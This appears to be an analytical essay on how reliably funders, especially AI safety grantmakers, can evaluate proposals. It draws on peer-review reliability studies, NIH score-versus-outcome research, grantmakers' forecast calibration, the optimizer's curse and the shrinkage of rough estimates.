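*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so a funder would gain little by removing the unusually harsh or generous ones. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

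A funder can also add reviewers. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has reliability

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.26 for single reviewers at the Austrian Science Fund. At that level, three reviewers together reach 0.51, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a European Union programme, even before reviewers met to discuss the proposals.

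AI safety funders receive applications of very mixed quality, so these results suggest that they can screen out the weak ones fairly well. They should be much less confident about how they rank the rest, especially when one investigator does most of the evaluation. Adding reviewers will also help less than the formula implies, because grantmakers who share opinions about applicants tend to make the same errors.

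### Whether good scores predict good results

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so a more useful test is whether their scores predict what a project achieves. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. This held after they accounted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so reviewers had noticed something about the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

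Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%. Fewer than 20% of applications are now funded, so reviewers have to choose between applications in this range. The scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have chosen 58% of those that turned out to be in the top half for citations, compared with 50% on average in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

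These findings are less contradictory than they sound. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of 291 is about 44 citations, or 0.077 standard deviations. Squaring 0.077 gives about 0.6% of the variation, close to what Fang and colleagues found. So a funder who follows the scores across thousands of grants will get noticeably more citations, but the scores are almost no help in predicting which of two good grants will do better.

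Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save time by identifying the top 20% of applications and choosing among them by lottery. A lottery is harder to justify in AI safety, where some projects might do harm and a reviewer may know a specific reason to reject one. But it would make sense if a funder has ruled out those projects and has no good basis for ranking the rest.

AI safety grantmakers might do better than NIH panels because they can interview applicants, call former colleagues, change a project's plan and stop paying if it goes badly. Also, Li and Agha could follow only funded grants, so they could not measure how well the NIH had avoided bad ones. But AI safety grantmakers might do worse because they often support new people working on unsolved problems, while the NIH mostly funds established researchers in mature fields. The biggest difference is that citations are a tolerable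 measure of success in medical research but a poor one in AI safety.

### Language models as judges

Language models could provide many more opinions on each proposal, but it is hard to check whether those opinions are good. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that two human reviewers' scores often have a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4. If the correlation is 0.3, even a model that measured each proposal's true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) with one reviewer's scores. If a model's scores differed from the experts' scores, a funder could not tell which were wrong.

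Forecasting questions avoid this problem because the answer eventually becomes known. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus do better than the public but worse than the best human forecasters. This gives some support to tools like the one FutureSearch used to predict whether outside organisations would take up a project's work. But most Metaculus questions are about public events, which get plenty of news coverage. A model that does well on them may do much worse at predicting whether a new alignment method will work, and it would get no practice at predicting whether that method lowers existential risk.

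### How funders' own forecasts have turned out

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has checked its staff's predictions about their own grants. Investigators who recommend a grant can add forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts across all of the organisation's areas and had scored 743 as true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found that the forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened roughly 30% of the time.

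The exception was events that investigators considered more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained eight forecasts, so it is weak evidence by itself. A commenter on the EA Forum version of Prieto's post pointed out that other groups leaned towards overconfidence too. A line fitted to all the groups had a slope between 0.77 and just under 1 (a 95% interval). A slope of 1 would be perfect, and anything lower suggests overconfidence.

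Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. About half of the events happened, so an investigator who gave every event a 50% chance would have been well calibrated but learned nothing about any grant. The Brier score also measures how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

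This score breaks down as

Brier score = 0.250 − resolution + calibration error.

Resolution measures how much the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Prieto put it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. Someone would get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, where 31% of one group and 69% of the other happened. That is useful, but far from enough to predict confidently which grants will succeed.

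Investigators wrote most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might have done better with more time. They also usually scored their own forecasts, because they were in contact with the grantee. This means they could have leaned towards answers that made them look accurate. Another 487 forecasts were due but not yet scored. Untrained participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though they answered different questions and could update their answers.

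Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting work in March 2026, but its grantmakers still predict the results of their grants.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere used public information to find out how people had done with grants from the fund's early rounds. He worked mostly alone and didn't contact the grantees, because that would have taken much more work. He kept his assessments of individuals private, partly because they were speculative and a wrong one could seriously harm someone. He also thought most grantees had taken risky bets that were worthwhile even if they failed.

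A funder's record is hard to judge because a few grants can produce most of the value. If one grant in ten achieves 50 times as much as its cost justified and the rest achieve nothing, the fund has done very well even though 90% of its grants failed. Someone who looked at five of its grants at random would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only failures. An outside reviewer also cannot see what the rejected applicants would have done with the money, so a list of successful grantees does not show that the fund chose well.

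### Why these checks stop at milestones

Open Philanthropy's forecasts and Sempere's review test whether grantees did what someone hoped they would do, such as hire staff or publish research, but not whether the work lowered existential risk. When Muehlhauser listed Open Philanthropy's reasons for forecasting, he acknowledged that the organisation might never know whether its grant caused a grantee to succeed, but said it could check whether the events it predicted had happened.

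People can check whether a grantee reached a milestone on time, but nobody can observe a grant's counterfactual effect on risk. An investigator could therefore have an excellent record of predicting whether think tanks will hire analysts and still fund think tanks whose analysts have no effect on risk.

The long delay before any catastrophe makes learning even harder. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts that covered ten years or more. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them because many were too vague to score, and even precise ones could be hard to check.

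Forecasting an estimate does not solve this problem. In January 2022 GiveWell gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, its best guess for the value of a water treatment programme would be at least 6 to 8 times that of giving cash. By then it did not have enough new data to update its estimate, so it could not score the forecast on time. Coefficient could similarly predict how highly its staff will rate an AI safety grant in 2030, but that would only predict their opinion.

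### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder whose estimates are right on average should expect the projects it chooses to do worse than estimated, because it is more likely to choose a project if its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be large.

In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value are unbiased, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with 100.

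If the real differences between options are large, the chosen option is usually the best one, and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept this conclusion.

In AI safety the errors are much larger than in this example, because people's guesses differ by large factors. Suppose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the top of a 90% interval is about 86,000 times the bottom. That is very wide, but the low and middle estimates of a safety researcher's value in April 2026 were 24,000 times apart. If a donor compares ten equally good projects, the one with the highest estimate will typically look about 200 times as good as it is (10 to the power 1.5 × 1.54).

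### How far to discount a rough estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In 2011, Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, similarly argued that donors should not take expected value estimates literally, even when they are unbiased, because doing so treats a wild guess and a careful study as equally good evidence. He thought donors should start from a sense of how good similar projects usually are and let an estimate change their minds only as far as its reliability warrants.

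Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of τ orders of magnitude, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ. Then

log(adjusted value) = log(estimate) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

where both values are multiples of a typical project's value. If τ is 0.5 and σ is 1.5, the fraction is 0.25 ÷ 2.5, or 0.1. A project with an estimate of 100 times the typical value has a logarithm of 2, which shrinks to 0.2. The donor should therefore treat it as about 1.6 times as good as a typical project.

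The table shows how much an estimate of 100 times is worth under other assumptions.

| Error in the estimate (σ) | True values vary little (τ = 0.5) | True values vary a lot (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 orders of magnitude | 53 times | 84 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 40 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |

The adjustment changes the order of the estimates only when some are rougher than others. At τ = 0.5, a project carefully estimated at 5 times the typical value, with an error of 0.2, has an adjusted value of 4, so it should rank above the project with a rough estimate of 100 times. The adjustment also matters when a donor compares AI safety with mosquito nets, because the estimates for nets need much less shrinking.

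A donor still has to guess τ, because nobody has measured how much AI safety projects differ in value. A donor who thinks that most projects achieve little and a few are enormously important should use a large τ, which shrinks estimates much less. The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. If there are more extraordinary projects than it implies, the formula will shrink the highest estimates too much. Even so, a guess about the whole field is easier to discuss than a guess about every project.

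The optimiser's curse also affects grantmakers who don't use numbers. A grantmaker who reads 500 proposals and funds the ones that seem most exciting will fund some that seem exciting only because the applicants write well or the grantmaker misunderstood a weakness. The disappointment will be just as real, but there will be no written estimate to compare the results with. Grantmakers who rely on intuition therefore have the same reason as those who use numbers to be more sceptical of a thrilling proposal from a stranger than of a good one from a team with a long record.

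### Whether a rough model improves on intuition

Dickens and Sempere favour rough models partly because others can find the mistakes in them. The modellers commissioned by the Center for AI Safety add that a model can show which disagreements matter. In theirs, the discount on later research never changes the ranking of the programmes for professionals, so two donors who disagree about the discount could still agree on which of those programmes to fund. The modellers also warn that their method leaves out interactions between programmes, as well as effects that appear only once a field reaches a certain size.

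Gavin Leech argued the opposite in reply to a proposal by Sempere for evaluating longtermist work. Leech liked the proposal and thought longtermism needed evaluation, but he doubted people would use the results well. Like the critics whom Dickens answered, he thought intuition accounts for more than a model does, and he considered the feeling that a result is wrong to be the only protection against errors in the model. He had also told Sempere that people are bad at overruling a poor model, even when their original intuition was better.

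He expected an honest estimate of a longtermist project to span at least seven orders of magnitude, with part of the range below zero. Most people would find such a range uninformative and use only the average, which would waste the care that went into the rest of the estimate. He worried most about considerations that reverse the sign of an estimate, because another could always turn up and reverse it again.

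Sempere replied that these reversals threaten intuitive decisions just as much, and that a model only makes them visible. Where models are poor, he said he would demand grantmakers who can combine a flawed model with their own intuition, since the situation would otherwise be pretty hopeless. He also thought that estimates could rule out some bad options even if they could not rank the good ones. His example was Open Philanthropy's programme on criminal justice reform in the US, which gave away more than $130 million over six years. Open Philanthropy then made it independent, because it thought it could do more good per dollar through GiveWell's charities. Sempere believed that Open Philanthropy could have foreseen this with any decent system of evaluation.

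That example supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute. Evaluators can use data to compare criminal justice reform with global health, but they have no such data for comparing two AI safety agendas.

A small calculation shows when a poor model helps. Suppose a grantmaker's intuition about a project's value is typically off by 1 order of magnitude, and the model's estimate is typically off by 1.5.

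| What the grantmaker uses | Error if the two are independent | Error if they have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model alone | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Equal mix | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Best mix | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Leech is right that the grantmaker does worse if the model replaces the intuition. Sempere is right that combining the two can work better than using either alone, even though the model is clearly less accurate. But this works well only if the model adds something new. When the grantmaker makes up the inputs, the model repeats many of the intuition's errors, and weighting the two equally is worse than ignoring the model. Even the best mix, which gives the model a weight of only 14%, hardly improves on intuition.

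A rough model is therefore most useful when someone other than the grantmaker supplies the inputs, or when some of the inputs are facts, like the cost of AnimalHarmBench. Writing down an intuitive judgement before seeing the model's result also helps, because a large gap between the two is a reason to check both for mistakes.

### Where precision is worth paying for

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, estimates the value of projects in numbers whenever he can and relies heavily on those estimates. He says this works for his small team, particularly for comparing different kinds of work, such as improving government policy and supporting technical research. But he thinks most people are right not to do the same, because their estimates are often much worse than intuition.

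He also thinks that grantmakers put too much effort into close decisions. Suppose a grantmaker finds a project worth 10 times the funding bar and moves $1 million to it from a project that only just meets the bar. This does as much good as giving the funder an extra $9 million to spend at the bar. If the new project were worth 1.5 times the bar, the gain would be $0.5 million, and refusing $1 million to a project worth half the bar would gain the same amount. Finding the outstanding project is therefore worth 18 times as much as getting either of the close decisions right.

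The same arithmetic limits how much is worth spending on a close decision. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5 times the bar. On average it is worth the same as the bar, so the funder has no reason to prefer it to any other marginal project. If the funder could learn which value was right, it would fund the project if it was above the bar and another marginal project if it wasn't, for an average of 1.25 times the bar. On a grant of $43,000, about the LTFF's average, that knowledge is worth less than $11,000. A few days of an investigator's time could cost a good part of that and would not settle the question.

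Recognising a project worth 10 times the bar is especially valuable, but a rough estimate may not be enough to do it. Suppose the bar is the value of a typical project. If true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, a project has to look 100 times as good as the typical one before a donor should treat it as 10 times as good. About one project in six is at least that good, so the search is worthwhile. If true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5 orders of magnitude and errors have one of 1.5, only about one project in 44 is that good, and an estimate would have to reach ten billion times the typical value to identify it. The donor would then do better to fund a small first stage of several promising projects and see how they go than to refine the estimates.
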